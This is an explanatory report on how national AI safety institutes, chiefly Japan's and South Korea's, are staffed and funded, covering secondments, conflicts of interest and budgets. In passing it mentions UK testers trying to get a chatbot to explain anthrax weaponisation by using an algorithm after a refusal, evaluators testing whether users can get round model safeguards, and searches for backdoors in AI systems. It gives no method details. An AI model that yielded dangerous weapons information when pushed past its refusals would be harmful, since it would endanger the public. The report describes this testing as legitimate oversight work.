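# How AI safety institutes in Japan, Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and India are staffed

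## What the six institutes are and how their staff are counted

An AI safety institute is a public body, or a public network of bodies, that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI for a government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and India followed between February 2024 and January 2025. None of the six built a large new organisation. They borrowed people from ministries and companies, placed the institute inside an existing research body, paid university professors through grants, or linked partner organisations to a small centre.

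These institutes are most concerned with models from frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Testing such a model often means trying to make it do something dangerous. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature published in The Star, describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. When the chatbot refuses, they turn to a custom algorithm. Pre-release testing is when an outside body does this work before the developer releases the model, and the developer generally has to agree to it. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, and the US one works with companies through voluntary agreements.

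Testing is only part of the institutes' work, and its share varies a good deal between them. The UK's AI Security Institute also briefs policymakers, researches safeguards and has more than £15 million to award in grants. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and looks for hidden backdoors in rival states' AI systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Japan's institute has put much of its effort into guides for companies to check their own AI systems, and in September 2025 it released a free software tool to go with them.

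### How the idea spread

The two founding institutes, in the UK and the US, date from November 2023, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, although Japanese officials date the US one to February 2024, when it began to take shape inside NIST. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. "The US centre" is the clearer label here because its new name and the Canadian AI Safety Institute share the abbreviation CAISI.

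Japan founded its institute in February 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists eleven participants: the two founders (the United Kingdom and the United States), Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Several had no institute at the time, so for them the agreement was partly a promise to create one.

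The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, then in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver that July. At the fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names.

The Network's membership has also changed. In a presentation dated 1 July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed ten members: the US, the UK (the coordinator), Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Germany and Italy are not listed. Neither is India, although the Network held its fifth meeting there in February 2026, alongside the India AI Impact Summit. India's is therefore the only one of the six institutes that does not belong to the Network.

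### The six institutes

| Country | Founding date | Host body | Responsible ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), now called the Innovation Platform Agency | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, with the Digital Agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
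| Canada | November 2024 | A small office inside the ministry; researchers stay with their own institutions | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| France | January 2025 | None of its own; four existing public bodies do the work | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry |
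| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |

The dates mark different kinds of events. Singapore's is when it gave a new role to a university centre that had existed since 2022, while the French and Indian dates are those of government announcements.

A host body is the existing agency, research institute or university that legally employs an institute's staff. A different body may set the institute's direction. In Japan, for example, IPA, a public agency for information technology, employs the institute's secretariat staff. A council of twelve ministries and agencies sets policy, led by the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy for the prime minister. In France and India, partner organisations continue to employ most of the people who do the work, so no single employer's staff list shows how big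 each institute is.

### The British and American yardstick

The six institutes are usually compared with the two founding ones, in the UK and the US, and the UK's is by far the largest. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, reported that the UK institute had more than 200 staff as of September 2025, about 90 of them specialists, and a target of 300. It also said that the UK institute had hired university professors and people from Google and OpenAI, and had privileged access to the leading models and priority access to computing power. The UK institute currently describes itself in similar terms, listing over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Leung is a lab alumnus, meaning someone who used to do research, engineering or safety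 work at a frontier lab. The US centre also has lab alumni but is much smaller. The Cabinet Office put its staff at about 30, using a 2024 figure, whereas the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) put it at about 60. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the UK institute had more than three times the US centre's staff and almost six times its funding.

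Given that ratio, about 60 is the better of the two American estimates for 2026. If the UK has a little over 200 staff, and that is "more than three times" the US number, the US has somewhere under 70. With a US staff of 30, the ratio would be nearly seven. The figure of 30 probably describes the centre in its first year, when its target was 80. NIST gives no current headcount on the centre's page.

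The choice affects how Japan compares. In the same draft plan, the Cabinet Office called Japan's staff and budget overwhelmingly smaller than those of the UK and the US. Its own figures support this for the UK but not for American staff, since it counted 31 people in Japan and about 30 in the US. With the later American figure of 60, the US has roughly twice as many staff as Japan. The American budget for 2024 was also larger, at $10 million (about ¥1.5 billion) against the ¥380 million that Japan's institute received in a supplementary budget for the same fiscal year. The Cabinet Office was arguing for expansion and had reason to stress the gap.

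### Why headcounts mislead

Few of the people at these six institutes have just one job and one employer, which makes the institutes' headcounts harder to interpret.

Some staff are on secondment, which means their home organisation lends them for a fixed term and keeps their job open. A secondee may work full-time and contribute as much as any permanent employee, but leaves after a year or two. Others hold a concurrent post alongside another job, so two organisations count the same person. For example, Akiko Murakami, the director of Japan's institute, is also group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Holdings. Kenji Hiramoto, one of the deputy directors, ran a centre at IPA at the same time, as the institute noted in its recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025). Part-time staff complicate the count further. According to the guide, the institute lets highly specialised secondees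 work two or three days a week. It also has expert members, whom it pays by the hour, and working groups whose participants are unpaid.

Professors on research grants are even harder to classify. They are employed by a university, continue to teach, and may spend only part of their time on the funded project. Counting all of them and their students can make a small office look like a large institute, a problem that matters most for Canada. France and India raise a similar problem with partner organisations, which may have hundreds of employees but only a handful working on AI safety.

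Japan shows how far the numbers can move even within one government. Three official documents appeared in less than four months:

- The recruitment guide of 26 December 2025 gives 35 staff, 20 of them full-time. The fact sheet that contains these numbers bears the date 26 December 2026, almost certainly a misprint for 2025.
- The institute's status report of 31 March 2026 gives "approximately 30", full-time and part-time together.
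- The Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April 2026 gives 31, including concurrent posts held by people from IPA and from RIKEN, a national research institute.

A committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had also used the figure of 30, a week before the guide came out. Departures could explain some of the drop from 35 to 31, but the government had just decided to double the institute's staff, and recruitment was under way. None of the officials published how they counted staff, but it seems more likely that they counted differently.

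Of the 35 people, 20 worked full-time at the institute and 15, more than two in five, had less than a full-time job there. If all 15 worked the two or three days a week that the guide describes for part-time secondees, their labour would equal that of six to nine full-time people, and the whole institute's that of 26 to 29. This rough estimate could well be too high, since some of the 15 may have worked less often. The institute therefore had 20, about 27 or 35 staff in the same week, depending on whether one counts only full-time staff, full-time equivalents or everyone.

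Even an exact full-time equivalent would not show how many people test models. The guide describes seven teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, practical use, security, standards and international work. The technology and security teams do most of the technical evaluation, while much of the other work is drafting and coordination among ministries, companies and foreign institutes. In the UK, by the Cabinet Office's count, a little under half of the staff were specialists. The totals of 31 and 200 therefore cover different mixes of staff, and the Japanese documents give no breakdown by team that would allow a better comparison.

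It is also unclear who counts as staff at the US centre. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join through federal hiring or as guest researchers, among other routes. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's funding at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 and suggested borrowing staff as a stopgap. Partner agencies could lend employees without being reimbursed for their salaries, and a federal law on personnel exchange allows temporary assignments from other institutions. Borrowed staff would do the centre's work without necessarily appearing on its payroll. IFP thought such measures insufficient even for a minimal version of the centre.

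Individuals can be hard to classify too. Paul Christiano, once a researcher at OpenAI, led AI safety work at the US centre. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he had left the centre but remained a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department, and had to stay out of government work on OpenAI. A list of lab alumni currently in government could reasonably include or omit him.

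### Sorting institutes by strategy

Size is an unreliable guide, so one might sort the institutes by purpose instead. In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office did this by distinguishing three approaches, and it proposed that Japan take the best of each.

The UK and the US form the first group. Their governments build their own testing capacity to hold a technical advantage and avoid being caught unprepared by a new model. The second group, listed as the EU with France in brackets, relies mainly on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and the rules of the single market, and uses technical expertise to support enforcement. Singapore, Canada and South Korea make up the third group. They rely on open-source software and the research community, and aim to produce guidance that developers can put into practice. The Cabinet Office then described a fourth, Japanese model, but left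 India out. In the Japanese model, government and industry write the benchmarks together, and the government keeps enough testing capacity to base policy on the results.

The scheme is useful as an account of the institutes' purposes because it explains why a government might not want 200 employees. An institute that mostly adapts others' research needs staff who know the researchers, and it can leave much of the laboratory work to outsiders. Finding dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model, however, requires engineers on staff who can do the work themselves, on short notice and with confidential access.

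This grouping is much less useful for describing how the institutes are staffed. The third group contains three different employment arrangements: South Korea's institute is part of a government research institute, Singapore's is part of a university, and Canada's pays for work by researchers employed at other institutions. France is grouped with the EU because the same law applies to both, but the European Commission has an AI Office with its own staff, while the French institute has no separate legal existence. The Japanese model was a plan, and in the same document the Cabinet Office conceded that the institute lacked the people and money to evaluate AI systems itself and mostly used the results of its partner research bodies.

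## Borrowed staff: ministries and companies in Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute hires some people directly, borrows officials and company employees, and shares staff with the rest of its host body, IPA. When the government decided in December 2025 to double the institute's size, one of the Cabinet Office's first steps was to ask the ministries to lend more officials.

### Loans, hires and contracts

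Secondees keep a job at their home organisation, but people hired by IPA have no such job to return to, which matters if their contract is short. In the slides *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (January 2026), AISI Japan's secretariat proposed offering private-sector recruits stable employment instead of fixed-term contracts.

Much of the institute's headcount consists of people who also hold other posts inside IPA, an arrangement that involves no loan. According to AISI Japan, 20 people worked only for the institute in January 2026, and those with concurrent posts brought the total to a little over 30. The secretariat also wanted to try cross-appointments, in which two employers formally divide a researcher's time, and planned to explore them first with four research institutes that already work with it.

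When the institute contracts out work, it buys a finished product. The people who make it stay at their own company, under its managers, and don't count toward the institute's headcount. For example, NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful output. The institute then released it under its own name, as the Cabinet Office noted in its draft plan of April 2026. Most of the conflicts of interest arise because a company can lend the institute an employee and sell it services at the same time.

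### An office inside IPA

IPA, which employs the institute's staff, changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency on 5 June 2026, according to Washinmura's *Japan's IPA Unveils New Brand Identity with 'Beyond Digital' Tagline* (2026). IPA describes the change as part of a rebranding and kept its Japanese name and abbreviation. English documents from before and after that date therefore use different names for the same agency.

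Two committees connect this small office to the rest of the government. The Cabinet Office leads one of them, a policy council where bureau chiefs from 12 ministries and agencies sit with representatives of five related organisations. The institute's membership lists contain 13 government entries because the Cabinet Secretariat is represented by both its National Security Secretariat and its National Cybersecurity Office. The other government members include the Digital Agency, the police and the ministries for the economy, defence, health, agriculture and transport.

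The second committee deals with the institute's own projects. The economy ministry's January 2026 spending plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, puts the committee's members at the level of section heads, a rank or more below the bureau chiefs. They come from the same ministries and related organisations, and the institute's director chairs the meetings.

The five related organisations are IPA itself and four research institutes:

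- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT)
- RIKEN, which does research across the natural sciences
- the National Institute of Informatics (NII)
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)

Each partner has signed an agreement to do joint research with the institute and give it advice and information. Their researchers stay on the partners' payrolls unless someone arranges a concurrent post, as RIKEN has done.

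Akiko Murakami, the director, started in IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999, moved to its software development laboratory in 2016 and joined Sompo Japan Insurance in 2021. She is still an executive officer and chief data officer there, and since 2025 has also held a group post as executive vice president at the parent company. In December 2025 the institute had two deputy directors, Kenji Hiramoto and Suguru Nishimura, and only Nishimura worked there full-time. He had previously worked at the communications ministry, the consulate in Sydney and the Cabinet Office. An institute presentation from July 2026 lists a third deputy, Satoshi Sekine, and an executive officer for strategy governance, Takamitsu Asaoka.

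The secretariat below them has also changed quickly. The December 2025 recruitment guide listed seven teams. By March 2026 there were six, with no separate team for international work, and by July there were three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. This was probably a sensible step for an office that expected to double, since 20 full-time people across seven teams is only about three per team.

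### How a company lends an employee

Under the institute's recruitment guide of December 2025, a company lending an employee signs a secondment contract with IPA. IPA then pays the company for the employee's work, based on IPA's salary scale. In an ordinary secondment of this kind, the company continues to pay the employee.

This lets the employee's career and pension continue as before, but it can cost the company money. As an invented example, an engineer might earn ¥12 million a year when IPA's scale allows ¥8 million for the post. Unless the engineer accepts a pay cut, the company loses ¥4 million a year as well as the engineer's labour. The institute did not explain in the guide who covers such a gap. Large companies with a long-term interest in AI policy can afford to treat the expense as an investment, but a start-up with ten engineers probably cannot.

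A full-time secondee joins one of the teams as a core member. The institute looks for basic knowledge of AI, risk management and security, the ability to write guidelines and teaching material, and a score of at least 730 on TOEIC, an English test. For the technology team, it wants people who have developed AI systems and know how to evaluate them. For other teams, it mentions backgrounds in consulting, quality management, certification and public affairs.

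The secondee goes back to the home company one day a month. The institute says this day is for reporting to the company and finding out what it needs. When the loan ends, the secondee returns permanently. The guide presents the secondment as a career step, after which a former secondee might become a company's specialist in AI governance, security or evaluation.

Companies and individuals can also take part in less demanding ways:

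| Arrangement | Time given | What IPA pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time secondment | Full-time, with one day a month back at the company | Salary at IPA's scale, to the company |
| Part-time secondment, for highly specialised people | Two or three days a week | Salary at IPA's scale, to the company |
| Expert member | Individual assignments | An hourly fee |
| Working group | Meetings and trials | Nothing |

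Companies exert much of their influence on the institute through unpaid groups, whose members never join its staff. These groups are larger than the institute itself. The institute reported that more than 30 organisations took part in its business demonstration working group in the year to March 2026. They worked in four subgroups, on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or system meets a standard). About ten companies also joined a task force on the institute's free testing tool.

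Besides the salary payment, the institute offers companies that lend staff recent information, as far as confidentiality allows, and gives priority to their requests for seminar speakers. The companies may also propose work that they think society needs, although the institute decides whether to do it. The institute assures them that lending someone will not exclude them from most public contracts.

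### Conflicts of interest

That assurance contains the guide's main conflict-of-interest rule. A company that lends someone to the institute cannot bid for the project that person works on, but can bid for any other. The same limit applies when someone holds a concurrent post or works at the institute as a side job. IPA may have wider procurement rules, but companies use these terms to decide whether to lend someone.

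How well the rule works depends on how separate the projects are. In its January 2026 plan, the economy ministry described two projects, one to produce guides and testing tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and one to build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and methods for scoring the answers). Hiramoto and Nishimura were in charge of both at the institute, and private contractors were to do much of the work.

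Suppose a software company has lent the institute an engineer who is helping to design the benchmarks. The company cannot bid to build the benchmarks, but it can bid to build the testing tool for agents, even though its employee knows what the benchmarks will measure and works in the same small office as the people running the tool project. She could help whoever writes the company's bid without revealing anything confidential, just by mentioning on her monthly visit which problems the institute finds most interesting. She has a reason to help, because the company will decide on her next job.

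A ban on bidding does not stop secondees from influencing standards. Members of the institute's standards team chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese industrial standards for AI, and served as secretaries on the national committee for international AI standards. If some of them were company secondees, they helped write rules for their own industry. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any were, because the institute names its executives in its organisation charts but not the companies that lend it staff. The guide also has no rule against secondees evaluating products made by their own company or its competitors.

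Murakami's position as director raises a similar problem. Read literally, the bidding rule would exclude Sompo from almost everything the institute buys, since she is responsible for all of it. Sompo mainly uses AI, so the institute's judgement of a model matters less to it than to a developer. But insurers have an interest in which AI failures count as the user's fault and which precautions count as reasonable, and the institute publishes guidance on incidents and company governance. There is no sign in the institute's documents that Murakami has favoured Sompo. A public statement of the decisions from which she withdraws would still be useful.

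IPA, the host body, also has mixed roles. Its tasks have included investments and loan guarantees in semiconductors, AI and related fields since August 2025 (Matano 2026, *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*). The same agency helps to finance AI companies and employs the people who are supposed to test AI systems impartially. Separate departments presumably handle the two jobs, but a negative evaluation of a company that IPA had backed would be awkward for both.

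The case for the narrow rule is mostly practical. A large technology company would have little reason to lend an engineer if doing so barred it from all business with IPA, which also handles cybersecurity, data systems and digital skills. A total ban would therefore tend to leave the institute with secondees from companies that have nothing to sell in the field and often little to teach it. The monthly visits also have a public use, because an institute that writes guidance for companies needs to learn which parts they can follow, preferably from someone who understands both sides. Former secondees may also bring safety practices back to their companies, which is a large part of what the Japanese government wants from the institute.

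So far, companies have had limited reason to capture the institute, because most of its output is voluntary guidance. Certification would change this, because a company could win or lose customers over the wording of a benchmark that its secondee had helped to write. In its April 2026 roadmap, the Cabinet Office planned to study a certification scheme for AI first and then establish one within about three years. The present terms seem acceptable for an advisory body but look too weak for one whose tests decide who gets a certificate. Publishing the secondees' home companies and keeping secondees out of evaluations that affect those companies would take little effort, and would probably discourage fewer companies from seconding staff than a wider ban on bidding would.

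### Thirteen officials from the ministries

A large part of the institute's growth was to come from seconded officials. Until January 2026, only three ministries had lent it staff. The secretariat wanted every related ministry to lend staff and asked for about 25 officials, including some for administrative work. In mid-February, the Cabinet Office began asking the ministries for secondees, but its plan had room for only 13, and in April it said that number was still under discussion.

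The Cabinet Office expected officials at the level of assistant director or section chief, which are junior and middle-ranking posts, although it would accept any rank if the person could do the job. They were to arrive between April and about July 2026 and stay for one to two years. It divided the 13 posts by task:

| Task | Posts |
|---|---|
| Administration: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel, internal rules, and relations with government and companies | 3 |
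| Liaison with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, with data quality and certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| A survey of how people and organisations use AI, including improper development and use | 1 |

None of these posts is mainly for testing models. The three security officials might take part in technical evaluation, but their job description also covers national security policy, and a junior ministry official might not be able to attack an AI system. The other ten posts are for administration, coordination, writing guidelines and collecting information.

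The posts are still useful, because the institute's researchers would otherwise have to draft contracts and answer the ministries' questions themselves. The secretariat had asked for officials partly because they know the government's rules on budgets and procurement. For the technical work, the institute was hiring AI engineers at the same time, most of them researchers. Ministry officials can also help write sector guidelines. A health official knows which rules already apply to a hospital, and a ministry is more likely to use a guideline that one of its own people helped to write. But the official may also bring the ministry's view of how strictly to treat its industry.

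The short terms are harder to defend. If all 13 officials came for one to two years, the institute would have to replace between 6 and 13 of them in an average year. A newcomer who needs three months to learn the job would spend an eighth of a two-year loan, or a quarter of a one-year loan, learning it. The single foreign liaison post seems especially vulnerable to turnover, because partners abroad would have to deal with a new person every year or two. But officials return to their ministries knowing more about AI safety, which the governing party explicitly wanted when it called on the whole government to send people.

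### Sixty, 100 or 200 staff

The expansion began on 19 December 2025 with two announcements. One was a set of urgent proposals for the institute from a subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. The subcommittee wanted the staff to grow quickly from 30 to 60, with the UK institute as the benchmark. It said every ministry should lend officials, and those involved in digital policy should lend several. It also proposed letting the institute pay experts more than civil-service rates and having the Cabinet Office help supervise and fund it.

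On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people, as in the UK, and to draw them from all ministries, industry and universities. The published extract of her instructions contains no deadline. Four days later the cabinet adopted its basic plan for AI, in which it promised a smaller but immediate increase, to about twice the current staff.

In January 2026, AISI Japan's secretariat proposed to reach 60 staff first and then a level comparable with the UK's, which it put at around 100 people, half the prime minister's figure. It may have been counting only specialists, of whom the UK had about 90. The Cabinet Office used the same two steps in its April roadmap, with 60 staff in fiscal year 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal year 2028.

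Even the first step, to 60 people, is demanding. If the institute had 31 people, lost none and received all 13 officials, it would still be 16 short. With the 25 officials the secretariat had asked for, it would have been only four short. The roadmap then calls for 40 more people over two years. At that pace, the institute would reach the prime minister's 200 five years later, in fiscal year 2033. It also has to compete for AI specialists, who are scarce in Japan and abroad, under limits on public-sector pay.

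Japan found money for its institute more easily than staff. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion for the institute's expansion in the supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous supplementary budget. The UK institute's £66 million a year is worth ¥13.2 billion at ¥200 to the pound, the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used in its comparison. For one year, then, Japan's institute had two-thirds as much money as the UK's, but less than a sixth of the staff.

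That comes to roughly ¥280 million for each of the 31 people in Japan, compared with at most ¥66 million in the UK. A staff this small cannot do that much work itself, and the government did not expect it to. The money was to pay for test methods for Japanese-language output, safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and research by AIST on robots that work alongside people. It was also to pay for preparatory studies on testing models before release, including a dedicated facility.

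Under the economy ministry's January plan, the Cabinet Office transfers part of the supplementary money to the ministry, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA pays private companies under contract. The institute had to deliver a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three datasets, an evaluation program and a certification framework by March 2027. For many of its employees, the expansion therefore means choosing contractors, writing specifications and checking the results, at least until more researchers arrive. It also gives companies much more work to bid for while their employees are on loan to the institute.

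A supplementary budget can pay for datasets and equipment, but it is a poor way to fund permanent jobs, because people who give up a career elsewhere want to know they will still have a salary in three years. The party proposed regular grants from both the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry to solve this problem. It matters much less for secondees, who have jobs to go back to, which is one reason a government with irregular funding might prefer to borrow staff.

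### Too many supervisors

In its status report of March 2026, the institute complained that its structure made it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly" in a field where, by its own account, products change every month or quarter. It called itself a "virtual organization" with many related bodies, several layers of governance, and different rules and computer environments for handling information. It contrasted this with the UK, where a single ministry contains both the AI safety institute and the people who decide policy.

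The complaint is easy to understand from the organisation chart. The Cabinet Office leads on policy, the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise IPA, and much of the relevant research is done at the four partner institutes. A joint project between a RIKEN researcher, a company secondee and a police official may need three organisations to agree on who can see the data. This is a nuisance for a public guideline, but it would be a more serious obstacle for work on an unreleased model, because the developer would want to know exactly who had access. The Cabinet Office planned to protect information through Japan's security clearance system, which should help with trust, but clearance takes time.

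In response, the Liberal Democratic Party proposed making the Cabinet Office a formal supervisor of the institute's work. The Cabinet Office sets AI policy but has to pass the money through the economy ministry, and the change would give it a direct say over that money. It would also give IPA a third supervisor, about a year after the Digital Agency became the second in April 2025. Whether this would speed up decisions depends on whether the economy ministry gave up some control in exchange. The Cabinet Office said in April that the change would require a new law, and it aimed to examine the change during the spring. The institute's July 2026 presentation still listed only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.

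The host body has also been growing in other ways. Matano, an executive officer at IPA, warned in May 2026 that adding tasks and departments without connecting them would scatter people, budgets and information. In October, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced a team of ethical hackers inside IPA to counter cyberattacks, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch team of white-hat hackers to counter waves of cyberattacks*. The team could be useful to the institute's security staff, but it could equally end up recruiting from the same few people.

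It is unclear how far the expansion had progressed by late 2026. In May, Murakami said that the institute had 30 staff as of March and planned to grow to about 60. On 14 July the cabinet approved a second basic plan for AI, which again included strengthening the institute. That month, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) still described the doubling as a plan, but this wording came from the December 2025 policy and may not have reflected the latest arrivals. Neither presentation gives the number of ministry secondees who had started work.

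The AI law was also still under review. On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group presented an outline for revising it, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Companies that provide highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report to the government if criminals could use their systems for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. The rules would also cover foreign companies, and only companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties. If this becomes law, the government will need people who can judge the reports, and employees on loan from the reporting companies would be a poor choice.

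## Institutes placed inside a research organisation: Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore had less need than Japan to borrow staff, because each put its AI safety institute inside an organisation that already employed researchers. South Korea created a new unit within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government laboratory. Singapore gave the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), the additional title of AI safety institute.

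### What a host supplies and controls

A host research organisation is a host body whose main business is research. Like IPA in Japan, it gives a new institute a legal employer, a pay scale, an office and staff to handle contracts and accounts. It can also supply the researchers. A computer scientist who moves to the institute from another of the host's laboratories keeps the same employer and normally the same salary grade, so nobody has to negotiate a secondment or cover a difference in pay.

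The institute also inherits the host's rules, including its pay scale, and recruits through the host's personnel office. Its money usually passes through the host's accounts. The head of the host may want to use the researchers, posts or computers for other work. The available staff are experts in the host's earlier work, which is unlikely to have been AI safety.

An institute might want a virologist to judge whether a chatbot's answers would help someone make a pathogen. An institute with its own budget could advertise the job the next day, but one inside an electronics laboratory might first have to persuade its host to create a post in a field nobody there knows, at a grade the personnel office can justify. The host would have no particular reason to refuse, but it could easily put the request off until next year.

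### A new unit inside ETRI

The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the Korean institute at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024 and said it would be set up at ETRI, as reported in Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). ETRI dates from 1976. At the end of 2023 it had about 2,700 employees, including some 1,900 researchers, and a research budget of $560 million, according to MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. After the announcement, officials visited the UK, the US and Japan to see how their institutes worked, and the Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024.

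ETRI's organisation chart lists the AI Safety Institute beside laboratories for AI computing, telecommunications and the metaverse. The institute's office is in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, while ETRI has its headquarters in Daejeon. The two are much closer legally and administratively. Anyone who wants a job at the institute must apply through ETRI's recruitment site, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page.

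The government's plan of October 2024 gave the institute three research divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that 10 ETRI employees would run it at first, together with people seconded from other institutions, and that about 20 new staff would join later. On the opening day, The Asia Business Daily reported eight ETRI employees, two fewer than planned. The institute planned to have 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30.

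| Date | Staff | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (plan) | 10, then about 20 more | ETRI employees at the opening, followed by new staff; secondees are extra |
| 27 November 2024 | 8 | ETRI employees sent to the institute |
| January 2025 (plan) | 18 | The institute |
| No date given (target) | About 30 | The institute |
| September 2026 | 7 | The evaluation office only |

The plan to more than double the staff in about five weeks was reasonable for a unit of ETRI, though it would have been reckless for most new organisations. Eighteen people are less than 1% of ETRI's researchers, and the full 30 would be about 1.1% of its employees. ETRI could probably have filled every post from its own staff. It was harder to get permission and money for permanent posts, and to find people who knew how to test a large AI model.

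### Six people who test models

Neither the institute nor the science ministry seems to have published a staff total for 2025 or 2026. The most recent figure covers only the AI safety evaluation office. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the parliamentary committee for science, obtained staffing data from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, an article for the news site ZDNet Korea, that the office had seven people, six to test models and one to deal with law and standards.

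Those six have a wide remit. They run the models themselves to find out whether someone could use them for hacking, whether they give out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get around the developer's safeguards. In the UK, separate specialist teams work on each question.

If the policy and technology divisions were each about as big as the evaluation office, the whole institute would have a little over 20 staff, between the plan for January 2025 and the target of 30. This is a rough guess. The divisions may well differ in size, so the true number could easily be five or more higher or lower.

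Lee Jeong-heon's office compared South Korea's six evaluators with 34 people in the US, 31 in Japan and about 200 in the UK. This exaggerates the gap, because the Japanese and British figures cover all staff, and the American one looks like the old estimate from the US centre's first year. The fair comparison is with the UK's more than 100 technical staff, which is about 17 times as many as South Korea has.

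The institute's computing equipment is also modest, with five servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. The servers have graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models. According to the lawmaker's office, this is not enough to test the largest models thoroughly, or models without safeguards.

### Money in 2026 and 2027

In October 2025 the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, expected funding to increase sharply in 2026 and planned to use it to expand testing and work more with groups such as the American company Scale AI (Yoo 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The 2026 budget was ₩8.9 billion, or roughly $6 million.

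By the lawmaker's figures, the UK institute had nearly 14 times as much money as South Korea's, Japan's had nine times as much because of its supplementary budget, and the US centre had about two and a half times as much. The gap with the UK looks smaller per person. If the South Korean institute had 30 people, it would have close to ₩300 million for each of them, about half the British amount. This has to pay for their computers as well as their salaries.

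The institute competes for money with the rest of South Korea's AI policy, and so far it has done badly. Another lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, went through the science ministry's draft budget for 2027, and 박 (2026) reported the results in the ETNews newspaper article *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ministry planned to spend ₩6.1 trillion on AI models, data and computing. It put aside ₩27.4 billion, or 0.3% of its whole budget, for everything it classed as AI safety and trust, including evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), measures against deepfakes, and ethics.

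Safety spending would still rise by 36% in 2027, but the gap widens because spending on performance and infrastructure would rise by 116%. In 2024 the ministry spent 36 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety, and under the 2027 draft it would spend 224 times as much. A single project to buy servers would cost 140 times the safety budget.

Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because servers are expensive and safety research mostly needs people. The 36% increase implies that the ministry had about ₩20 billion for safety and trust in 2026. If the institute's ₩8.9 billion is part of that sum, it received somewhat under half. Even if its budget grew as fast as the whole category, it would have about ₩12 billion in 2027. That might pay for some extra evaluators and several more servers, but it would not pay for anything like the British institute.

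### The AI Basic Act and the institute's status

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026, but the institute is still an affiliate of ETRI. Lee Jeong-heon wants parliament to amend the Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and the power to choose its own staff. He argues that its present status makes it hard to hire specialists and to evaluate AI independently.

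On the day the institute opened, The Asia Business Daily already described its shortage of staff as a limitation of being an ETRI affiliate. It pointed to the UK institute, which had about 130 people at the time and reportedly paid some of them as much as ₩200 million a year.

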